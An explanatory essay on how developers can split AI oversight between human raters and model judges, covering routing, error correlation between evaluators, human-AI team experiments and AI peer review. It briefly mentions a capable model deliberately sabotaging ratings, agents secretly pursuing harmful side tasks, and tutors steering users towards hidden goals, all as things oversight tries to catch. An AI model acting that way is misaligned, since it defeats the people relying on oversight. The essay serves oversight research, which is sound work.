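# Dividing oversight work between humans and models by who knows what

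## What oversight work is and why it can be divided

Oversight of an AI system means checking what it does or produces, during training, testing or use, to catch errors and harmful behaviour before they do damage. The checker, called an evaluator, may be a person or another AI model. Much of the work is ordinary reading and judging, such as deciding whether an answer is true, whether a program does what the user asked, or whether a plan is safe to carry out. People and models make different mistakes, partly because they know different things. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the two can share the work and judge better together than either does alone.

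Suppose the manager of a nursing home asks an AI model to draft a letter to the families of its 80 residents about a rise in fees. The model writes three pages. It gives last year's official inflation rate and calculates each resident's monthly share of a $600,000 loan for a new roof as $100. The home will repay the loan monthly over ten years at 6% annual interest. Further down, the letter invites families in difficulty to apply to the home's hardship fund. The prose is courteous and brisk, and it opens with the interest rate. Somebody should check the letter before it goes out, but it is not obvious who should do it.

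### Who evaluates, and what for

Developers use several kinds of evaluators. Paid raters, many of whom work through online platforms or outsourcing firms, mark outputs against written guidelines. Doctors, lawyers or programmers judge outputs that require professional training to assess. Users evaluate answers by rating them or complaining about them, and models increasingly judge other models' outputs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared paid raters with a model judge at Google DeepMind. The 475 raters divided up 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and judged whether each was accurate. A model with access to a search engine judged the same sentences.

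Such judgements are used in training, testing and monitoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare candidate answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In testing, the developer turns the judgements into a score for how good or how dangerous a model is. In monitoring, the judgements can be used to stop a system already in use, such as an AI agent about to run a destructive command.

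How much harm a rater's mistake does depends on how the rating is used. If a rater approves the letter's incorrect loan calculation during a test, the developer has one wrong score. In training, the same mistake rewards the model for arithmetic that looks tidy but is wrong, and the model may then repeat the error for every user. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn that raters under time pressure make errors, and that training on those errors teaches the system to produce work that looks good without being good. Their collection of oversight tasks includes detecting lies in a model's conversation and deciding whether an agent's plan is safe.

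Shi and colleagues also observe that oversight today ultimately depends on human judgement. This is true even when a model does the marking because, as Jain and colleagues point out, developers still use human input to train model judges and human judgements to evaluate them.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The inflation rate is public information that anyone can look up with a search engine, and a model with search can find it in seconds.

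Checking the loan calculation takes specialist skill because the arithmetic is right but the method is wrong. The draft charges ten years of interest on the full $600,000, although the interest should fall as the loan is repaid. It adds this $360,000 of interest to the loan, then divides the total of $960,000 by 120 months and 80 residents to get exactly $100 a month each. A rater who repeats the division will get the same answer. The standard repayment formula gives about $6,661 a month for the home, or $83 for each resident, so the families would overpay by roughly $160,000 over ten years. An accountant would spot the error at once, and so would a model that is good at such calculations.

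Checking the sentence about the hardship fund takes local or private context. Suppose the home closed the fund last spring and nobody updated the website. A careful outside checker, human or model, would find the old page and mark the sentence as accurate. More searching would make the checker more confident in the false claim, but the manager knows the fund is closed without looking anything up.

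The remaining question is whether families, some of whom have a dying parent in the home, will accept a letter that begins with an interest rate. This depends on what they value. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are more accurate than AI on such questions by definition, since the questions are about human preferences. But this only means that the families' own response settles the matter. A paid rater in another country has to guess at their feelings, just as a model does, and the model may guess better. Jain and colleagues add that values keep changing, and that a model is unlikely to work out what people want in wholly new situations unless somebody asks them.

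One person could hold all four kinds of knowledge, for example if the manager were a former accountant whose own mother lives in the home. But a developer who needs judgements on thousands of outputs cannot count on finding such a person for each one.

A developer who used whichever evaluator is better overall would often choose the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of paid raters. Xu and colleagues nevertheless give reasons against leaving oversight to models. A model judge may share blind spots with the model it is judging, and deceptive inputs may fool it. Jain and colleagues add that a capable model might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Because this last worry is about trust, it would justify a human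 check even on questions where the human knows less.

Human evaluators also err for reasons other than missing knowledge. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five weak points in human supervision: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context; their values differ and conflict; they can attend to only so much output; they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise; and they struggle to verify work beyond their expertise. Sending work to whoever has the relevant knowledge most directly addresses the lack of expertise. It may also ease the load on attention if models take the routine checks. It does little to reduce bias, and when families disagree about tone, it can help identify the right people to ask but can't settle whose answer should win.

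### Allocating functions between people and machines

Engineers faced the question of who should do what long before AI oversight existed. For air traffic control, Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long storage, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, brief storage, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Fitts, who edited the report, and nine fellow psychologists qualified the list because nobody could foresee what engineers would build. They also thought people were poor at monitoring automatic equipment, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead.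 The report comes closer to dividing work by knowledge when it discusses sharing decisions among people, where its rule is that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide. The pilot makes flight decisions on the spot because the pilot knows how much fuel remains and whether ice is forming. The ground controller plans the flow of traffic because the controller knows the weather and the traffic over a wide area.

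Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. They separated acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, and let a designer automate each to a different degree. A model might gather all the evidence on the nursing home's letter and decide nothing. They also cautioned that automation changes the work people do as well as taking over some of it. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, turned that caution into an objection to allocating tasks by list. The approach's nickname comes from "men are better at, machines are better at" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025). Such lists assume that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing anything else. Dekker and Woods argue that in practice people adapt their skills and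 routines to the machine, so the more pressing question is how to make the two work well together. Oversight research partly supports them. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters the evidence a model had gathered raised their accuracy at first, but brought no significant gain once the pool of raters had more practice. An allocation based on measured accuracy can still meet the objection if someone keeps measuring that accuracy.

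### Three ways to divide an evaluation

In routing, a rule or a person chooses whether to use the human's judgement or the model's for each whole item. Jain, Shi and their colleagues call this hybridisation. The rule often relies on the model's confidence, and when a model hands an item to a human instead of deciding it, this is called deferral. If the item is the entire letter, routing can only choose which error to let through. The manager catches the defunct hardship fund but passes the $100, while a model judge may correct the sum but pass the fund. Smaller items loosen this constraint. Jain and colleagues had their evaluators judge single sentences, although they did so because they could collect reliable reference answers more easily for sentences than for whole responses.

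Subtask delegation splits one evaluation into smaller questions and assigns each to a human or a model. The inflation rate could go to a model with search, the loan to an accountant, the fund to the manager, and the tone to a few of the families. Xu and colleagues automate much of this with GPT-5-mini, which breaks a question into parts, answers each, and gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. People answer the parts that score below 0.8 and may override the model's answers to the others. The model then combines all the answers into a final one.

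Splitting the work can miss faults that involve more than one part. In the letter, the offer of help from the hardship fund is much of what makes a steep rise sound humane. The families approved the tone with that offer included, so their approval no longer holds once the manager strikes the offer out as false.

In assistance, a person makes the judgement after seeing a model's evidence, reasoning or verdict. The manager would receive the source for the inflation rate and a worked repayment schedule, and then decide about the whole letter. This gives the evaluator more knowledge without dividing the letter among several evaluators. Its typical danger is automation bias, in which a person relies on a machine and so accepts its wrong advice or misses what it missed.

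These designs can overlap. Shi and colleagues distinguish assistance, which comes before the human judges, from hybridisation, which selects between judgements already collected. Under these definitions, subtask delegation is a form of assistance, because raters see the model's proposed answers to some of the parts. Unlike other assistance, though, it requires deciding who should get which part. A developer can also combine designs. Jain and colleagues sent people the sentences on which their model was least confident, along with the model's search results and selected quotations.

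### Complementarity and misassignment

A division of work achieves complementarity when the human and AI together do better than either does alone. Jain and colleagues cite the case of CriticGPT, a model that critiques AI outputs. Teams of people and CriticGPT did better than individual people but no better than CriticGPT alone, so a developer interested only in accuracy would have left the people out. The definition sets no minimum gain. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, basic routing reached 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. That counts as complementarity, but the gain may not be worth the cost of the raters.

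Misassignment means giving an item or subtask to an evaluator who lacks the knowledge it needs when another evaluator has that knowledge. Sending the hardship-fund sentence to an outside fact-checker is a misassignment because the manager was available to ask. If no available evaluator knows the answer, the problem is not misassignment, and reassigning the work will not help. Misassignment also differs from error, since an outside checker may guess correctly about the fund, and an accountant may make a mistake on a loan calculation that was correctly assigned to them.

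In December 2024, contract raters for Gemini reportedly received an instruction that makes misassignment more likely. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed TechCrunch's account of internal guidance, earlier guidelines had told workers for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to skip tasks if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines told them not to skip prompts that require specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they lacked the relevant knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously skip.

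A skipped cardiology question may still reach someone who knows the subject. Under the new instruction, someone who doesn't know it rates the answer, and the developer may train the model on a guess unless they read the note. A developer who reads it can keep the rater's view on whether the answer is clear and send the medical content to a cardiologist, which is a crude form of subtask delegation.

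## When a division can beat the better evaluator

How much a developer can gain by dividing work between raters and a model depends on how often one is right where the other is wrong. Average scores do not show this, because two evaluators who each score 65% may fail on different items or on the same ones, and if they fail on the same ones, there is nothing to gain by choosing between them. To measure how often they differ in this way, the developer needs items with known answers that the raters and the model have judged separately.

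Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 such items from eight datasets. Almost a third test knowledge of different cultures. The rest include the tasks on lies and unsafe plans, and questions about which of two replies a user preferred. In July and August 2026, 416 raters from the online platform Prolific judged the items under three conditions: unaided, and with two different kinds of help from a model. Three raters judged each item in each condition, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The figures below use only the unaided judgements, with the most common answer among the three raters taken as the human answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview each answered each item five times, and the most common answer counts as that model's answer.

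### The ceiling on what routing can gain

For Sonnet and the unaided raters, the results come to roughly this per 1,000 items:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Human wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

A router can beat Sonnet only by sending the raters some of the 127 items (12.7% of the total) that only they got right. If it sends them any of the 155 items (15.5%) that only Sonnet got right, it swaps a right answer for a wrong one. An oracle router, an imaginary router that picks a correct answer whenever either evaluator has one, would get 498 + 127 + 155 = 780 items right, or 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet and 62.5% for the raters.

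The same sums work for any pair of evaluators. If *b* is the share of items that both get right, then:

- human accuracy = *b* + opportunity
- model accuracy = *b* + risk
- oracle accuracy = *b* + opportunity + risk

The oracle's accuracy exceeds the better evaluator's by the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. Here the opportunity is smaller, so perfect routing would add 12.7 points to Sonnet's score. A large gain from routing requires a large risk as well as a large opportunity, because the risk items are also the ones the model contributes. If there were none, the raters would be right wherever the model was, and the developer could leave everything to the raters. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, the opportunity is 13.2%, the risk 14.2% and the oracle's accuracy 76.6%.

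The opportunity cannot exceed the model's error rate, so it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They excluded a test of finding backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%, which would have left the raters at most 4.2% of the items to correct. The 12.7% therefore comes from tasks chosen partly because models still fail at them, and a developer should not expect it across all oversight work. A stronger model would also leave fewer errors to correct.

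Part of the oracle router's ceiling is luck. If two evaluators answered yes/no questions by tossing coins, each would be right half the time, but at least one would be right on 75% of the questions, so an oracle router would score 75%. Something similar may be happening on the 800 items that ask which of two replies a user preferred. On the held-out test portion of these items, the raters scored 46.1% and Sonnet 53.4%, about what guessing would give, while the oracle reached 70.4%. No real router could achieve most of that gain, because little of it comes from knowledge. Some items are also probably in the wrong cell of the table, because the researchers required only that at least 90% of a dataset's reference answers be correct.

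The number of raters matters too. On the questions about culture, individual raters were right 60.2% of the time, and groups of three were right 71.0% of the time. A developer who pays for one rater per item can't count on the same opportunity to beat the better evaluator by dividing the work.

### What a real router has to achieve

No real router knows who is right. Suppose it starts from the model's answers and switches some items to the human. Let *c* be the share of the 127 opportunity items that it switches, and *w* the share of the 155 risk items. Switching an opportunity item corrects an error, while switching a risk item introduces one. Out of 1,000 items, the router gets this many right:

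653 + 127*c* − 155*w*

It beats the model only if 127*c* is greater than 155*w*, which means that *c* must be more than about 1.22 times *w*.

A router that switches 60% of the opportunity items and 30% of the risk items corrects 76 errors and introduces 46 or 47. Its accuracy is 68.3%, three points above Sonnet's. If it switches 50% of the risk items instead, it still corrects 76 errors but introduces 77 or 78, and its accuracy falls to 65.2%, just below Sonnet's. It falls below Sonnet even though it has some skill, since it switches items more often when the human is right. A router with no skill that sent a random half of the items to the raters would have an accuracy of 63.9%.

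For any other pair, the required ratio is the risk divided by the opportunity. With Gemini it is about 1.08, so a slightly less selective router would be enough. If the raters are more accurate than the model, the ratio falls below 1, but the division then has to beat the raters. In that case, the developer should start from the raters' answers and apply the same test in reverse to the items the router sends to the model.

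On the remaining 718 of the 1,000 items, both evaluators are right or both are wrong, so the router's choice affects only cost, because the developer pays raters for every item they see. The sums also give all errors equal weight. If approving an unsafe plan does five times as much harm as refusing a safe one, the developer has to weight the items accordingly before comparing. Even without weighting, few real routers beat the better evaluator by much. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the best routing policy for each set-up averaged 0.3 points below the better evaluator.

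Skipping the labelled items and following whichever evaluator is more confident can give worse results than following the less accurate evaluator alone. This can happen even when both are calibrated, meaning that they are right on 70% of the items they call 70% sure, and so on at every level. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, on yes/no questions, any fixed rule that sees only the calibrated evaluators' stated probabilities does worse than the less accurate evaluator on some set of items, unless the rule practically always follows the same evaluator.

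An example with 200 items shows how this can happen. On the first 100, the human answers "yes" every time with 70% confidence and is right on 70. The model answers "yes" to 60 of these items with 90% confidence and is right on 54, and it answers "no" to the other 40 with 60% confidence and is right on 24. Both evaluators are perfectly calibrated. But where they disagree, the human is more confident, so the rule follows the human and gets only 16 of the 40 right. On the second 100 items, the human and the model swap roles. Over all 200, each evaluator alone gets 148 right, and the rule gets 140.

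Calibration describes each evaluator separately, so a human who is right on 70% of all such items may be right on only 40% of those where the model disagrees. Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A calibrated evaluator who is completely certain, rather than just very confident, is always right, so it is safe to let one evaluator decide everything while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. In other cases, a developer needs either independent judgements or data on how the two evaluators' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Labelled items that both have judged supply such data.

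### Why shared errors lower the ceiling

If the raters' errors were independent of Sonnet's, both would be wrong on about 130 items in 1,000 (0.375 × 0.347). Both were wrong on 220. Since the two accuracies are fixed, each of the 90 extra shared failures removes one item from the opportunity and one from the risk. With independent errors, the opportunity would have been 217 items rather than 127, and the oracle would have reached 87.0% instead of 78.0%.

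The correlation between two evaluators' errors measures this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both evaluators fail on exactly the same items. On 3,163 test items, Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the raters and a model, against 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. An oracle router choosing between the two models would reach 74.9%, while one choosing between the raters and either model would reach 78.1% to 79.1%. At the raters' and Sonnet's accuracies, a correlation of 0.60 would cut the opportunity in the table above from 127 items to about 79. The raters were less accurate overall than either model, yet on seven of the eight datasets they were right on more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini was. A developer choosing a second evaluator should therefore consider how much its errors overlap with the first's, as well as its score.

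Other researchers have also found that models share many of their errors. They have to correct for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made this correction for 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, but some of its data come from the same public leaderboard, so it is not fully independent evidence.

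The pattern holds for newer models acting as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Across a larger set of leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's models. Some of the correlation may come from wrong reference answers, since accurate judges that all reject a wrong label count as erring together. The researchers found that extra label noise barely changed their estimate, but they tested this on weaker judges, whose many genuine errors would hide the effect of a few bad labels.

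The figure is even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but comparing separate studies only roughly shows how much more alike the models' errors are.

A vote among models cannot fix errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% probably overstates the group's ability, since with 15 models at least one will often pick the right option by chance.

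Low correlation is not enough, because a useful partner also has to be right often enough on the items where the model is wrong. A coin toss, for example, is uncorrelated with any model's errors. When Hossain and colleagues paired leading models with small open ones, the errors correlated at only 0.07. Yet a vote that mixed five small models with six leading ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok.

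### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with AI, mostly of older kinds. It reported results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

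On average, the combination beat both humans and the AI when humans were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every verdict. The reviewers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This explanation is a guess, but if true it would be bad news for oversight, where the model is often the stronger evaluator.

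The same researchers have since automated their review. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract their results. They included only experiments with generative AI, hardly any of which appeared in the earlier review. As of October 2026, combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The first comes from 451 experiments, so only about one in eight measured how the AI did by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the direction of the results is the same in two nearly separate sets of experiments, and a developer should not assume that a person who receives a better model's verdict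 will improve on it.

These averages are much less informative about routing. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. That person was both an evaluator and the router, and the advice could change their answer before they chose. A poor result might therefore occur because there was little opportunity, because people gave up correct answers they would have reached alone, or because they trusted the AI on the wrong items. Average scores cannot separate these explanations. In the hotel-review task, for instance, accuracies of 55% and 73% are compatible with any opportunity from 0 to 27%.

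Routing can keep the human's judgement independent by collecting it before the human sees the model's. If tests on labelled items show no gain, the developer can use the better evaluator for everything, whereas a person who sees the model's advice may keep overriding a better model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) treats the statistical combination of independent judgements as a separate case, in which gains are well documented. The negative averages are therefore weak evidence against routing, but they do not support it either, since a router still has to pick the right items.

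Berger and colleagues also suggest that a lack of feedback may explain why people have been poor at picking them. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review included any condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The rest gave people no direct way to learn when the AI was reliable. Results were somewhat better with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), although the evidence for a difference is tentative and no study had varied feedback experimentally. If the explanation is right, people need roughly what an automatic router needs, a record of who was right on past items.

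Very few experiments have tested a division of work fixed in advance. The 2024 review found three, each of which assigned separate subtasks to people and AI. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a sizeable loss or a large gain. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations performed better relative to the better party when there was some division of labour (*p* = 0.031). They call this finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

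## What people and models each know as evaluators

Dividing evaluation work in advance requires some idea of which tasks suit people and which suit models. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Xu and colleagues put 1,886 questions from nine existing collections to 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The people came from a Prolific pool with experience of testing AI, but they were not specialists in the subjects. They could search the web and consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so some of the knowledge credited to them may have come from a model.

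The scores below cover the 60% of questions that the researchers set aside for testing. The raters' column uses the majority answer of up to three people, and the model's column uses its most common answer over 20 tries.

| Collection | Task | Raters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Answer questions that require searching | 69.4% | 86.7% |
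| QuALITY | Answer questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve varied reasoning problems | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Web of Lies | Spot an assistant defending false answers | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spot an agent secretly doing a harmful side task | 42.2% | 57.8% |
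| Hidden Agenda | Spot a tutor steering a user towards a hidden goal | 83.3% | 81.7% |

The raters beat the model only on Hidden Agenda, by one conversation in 60. On SHADE-Arena, neither evaluator showed much skill. Of the 106 transcripts in the full collection, 71 were deceptive, so a judge who called them all suspicious would have been right about 67% of the time. Excluding SimpleQA, the raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the test questions.

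### Which errors each side makes

Xu and colleagues read the questions on which the raters and the model disagreed. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only the raters got right needed a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The questions that only the model got right required combining several facts, for example to find who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

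In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation, such as a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, and the model caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed behaviour that resembles everyday fraud. The model caught sabotage inside routine operations, such as a wrong amount in an allocation of funds, which can be found only by comparing each action with the instructions. On the remaining collections, people tended to do better with familiar facts and intuitive judgements, and the model with details buried in long texts, heavy computation and obscure facts. Those last patterns rest on just 5 to 14 questions per collection that only the human raters got right.

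These patterns seem plausible, but the researchers looked for them after they knew who had been right. Shi and colleagues tested the patterns on new material by turning them into written instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose whether a person or the AI should answer it. Averaged over eight datasets, this did 1.1 points worse than the AI alone and 3.3 points better than the raters alone, and either difference could be chance. Under one version of the instructions, GPT-5.4-mini followed the rule that people are good at web lookups and sent 98% of the FACTS Search questions to raters. Accuracy on those questions was about four points lower than the AI's alone, though this difference could also be chance. Lists of human and machine strengths go out of date quickly, as the psychologists who drew up the 1951 list for air traffic control expected.

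Stronger models than GPT-5-mini were available and would probably have beaten the raters by more. Specialist raters would have done better against GPT-5-mini, probably most of all on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Xu and colleagues note that the model may have seen some of these public questions during training, which would inflate its scores.

### Opportunity by domain

Shi and colleagues used newer models and tasks closer to real oversight, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model either. The next table compares their unaided raters with Sonnet on the test questions. The third column of figures shows the opportunity and the fourth shows the risk.

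| Dataset | Domain | Raters | Sonnet | Only raters right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune | Which reply a user preferred | 46% | 53% | 17% | 24% |
| SHADE-Arena | Deceptive agents | 61% | 69% | 16% | 24% |
| Liar's Bench | Deceptive messages | 47% | 47% | 15% | 15% |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning | 40% | 49% | 11% | 21% |
| CulturalBench | Facts about cultures | 71% | 73% | 11% | 13% |
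| FACTS Search | Facts on the web | 80% | 81% | 10% | 11% |
| SafeAgentBench | Unsafe household tasks | 85% | 78% | 10% | 4% |
| Diff-Aware | Bias and fairness | 38% | 84% | 7% | 53% |

The opportunity looks largest for user preferences and deception, but much of it may be luck, because both evaluators scored about what guessing would give on Attune and Liar's Bench. The datasets on which both did well are better evidence that the evaluators know different things, even though the opportunity there is smaller.

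SafeAgentBench is the one dataset on which the raters clearly beat Sonnet. It tests judgments about whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and its tasks are short and fully specified. The raters correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. The raters also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that the raters accepted. The raters were therefore more cautious than Sonnet, and their extra refusals were right more often than wrong. A developer might get some of the same benefit without hiring anyone by instructing Sonnet to refuse more readily. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was already closer to the raters. When they disagreed over unsafe tasks, the raters were right 20 times and Gemini 8 times; over safe tasks, the raters were right 13 times and Gemini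 14 times.

On Liar's Bench, Sonnet flagged deception more readily than the raters. In one group of conversations about insider trading, it flagged 31 honest reports that the raters correctly passed, while the raters flagged two that Sonnet correctly passed. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the raters missed. Raters are useful here for clearing false alarms, whereas on the household tasks they helped by raising alarms.

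On CulturalBench, much of the raters' contribution may come from the question format rather than from what they know from living in a culture. Each question lists several proposed answers, and the judge marks each as true or false. Exactly one is true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions. The raters were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements where Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, but in only 20 of the 153 where it marked exactly one. The raters may have known more about the cultures, or they may have assumed that a quiz question has one right answer. Telling Sonnet that questions usually have exactly one true answer would be an easy way to find out.

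### Specialist knowledge and reference answers

The raters did worst, relative to Sonnet, on Diff-Aware, which Shi and colleagues built from legislation and medical sources to test whether a judge can tell when treating groups differently is appropriate. Sonnet scored 84% and the raters 38%, a gap too large to be chance even though the test portion has only 58 questions. This fits the earlier result on GPQA Diamond, where lay raters trailed even a small model by 24 points. Neither result is much evidence of how doctors or lawyers would do.

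Comparisons of model judges with specialists are rarer because specialists' time is expensive. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research in which strong model judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on everyday chat, but note that agreement varies with the task and the people's expertise. For their own project, an AI coach for dental hygiene students, they compared cheap judges running on local computers with two commercial models rather than with specialists. On six of seven measures, they found no detectable difference between how well two of the local judges agreed with the commercial models and how well the commercial models agreed with each other. However, no dental hygienist has graded the coach's answers, and DeShong and colleagues point out that judges with the same bias can agree and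 all be wrong.

One proposal for a better test, when experts become available, is to have them grade the answers without seeing the model's scores. The model passes if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. This bar is sensible because demanding more agreement would require the model to match one expert's quirks.

A developer can sometimes supply a reference answer instead of having an expert make every judgement. To check the loan in the nursing home's letter, a judge normally has to know how to calculate repayments. A judge who can't may accept the draft's $100 a month because they would have made the same mistake. If an accountant has already written down that each resident's share is about $83, the judge only has to notice that $100 doesn't match. Most lay raters can do that, and so can a cheap model. The accountant works out the answer once, and the developer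 can reuse it to check a thousand drafts.

With a reference answer, a lay rater can reasonably evaluate tasks they otherwise shouldn't be assigned. But the reference has to be right, because a judge who follows a wrong one will reject a correct answer. In that case, a judge who knows the subject might do better without the reference.

A reference answer also covers only the question it was written for. A draft could reach $83 through two errors that cancel out, and there is no single correct text for the tone of the letter. For open-ended work, experts can instead write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. When a developer monitors a system in use, people keep asking it new questions that nobody has written reference answers for yet.

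### Peer review

Studies of academic peer review compare models with specialists, and the results conflict. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. For whole reviews, the project's page at CMU reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, which is close to a tie.

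King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found a much larger advantage for AI. They used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human reviews as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review was better on a list of topics it had fixed for each paper beforehand. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate.

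A model picked the winner, which is an obvious objection to the result. King and Worthington acknowledge research showing that models can prefer text by other models, and that overall scores can be too high for reviews that are fluent but generic. They chose a judge from a different company, but this only partly helps, since DeShong and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour familiar-sounding text as well as text from their own model family. King and Worthington therefore also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. Former editors of major journals, who judged a sample of pairs without knowing which review was which, also preferred the AI reviews.

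Rewriting removes differences in style, but GPT-5.5 may also agree with Claude about which criticisms matter. The Nature-family comparison gives some reason to suspect this, since it found 21.0% overlap between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers. A judge that would have raised the same points as Claude is likely to find them important. The editors' verdict does not have this problem, so it is more persuasive, although it covers fewer reviews.

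The two studies also disagree about accuracy. The scientists found more mistakes in the AI reviews than in the best human ones, and King and Worthington found far fewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than GPT-5.2, so models may have improved. But the studies also used different papers and human reviewers, so confirming this would require a comparison on the same manuscripts. King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons in which people and models reviewed the same manuscripts, and these also had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

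Conference organisers have so far added AI reviews without removing human ones. In the largest deployment to date, the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. Keeping both kinds of review is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether people or models review better.

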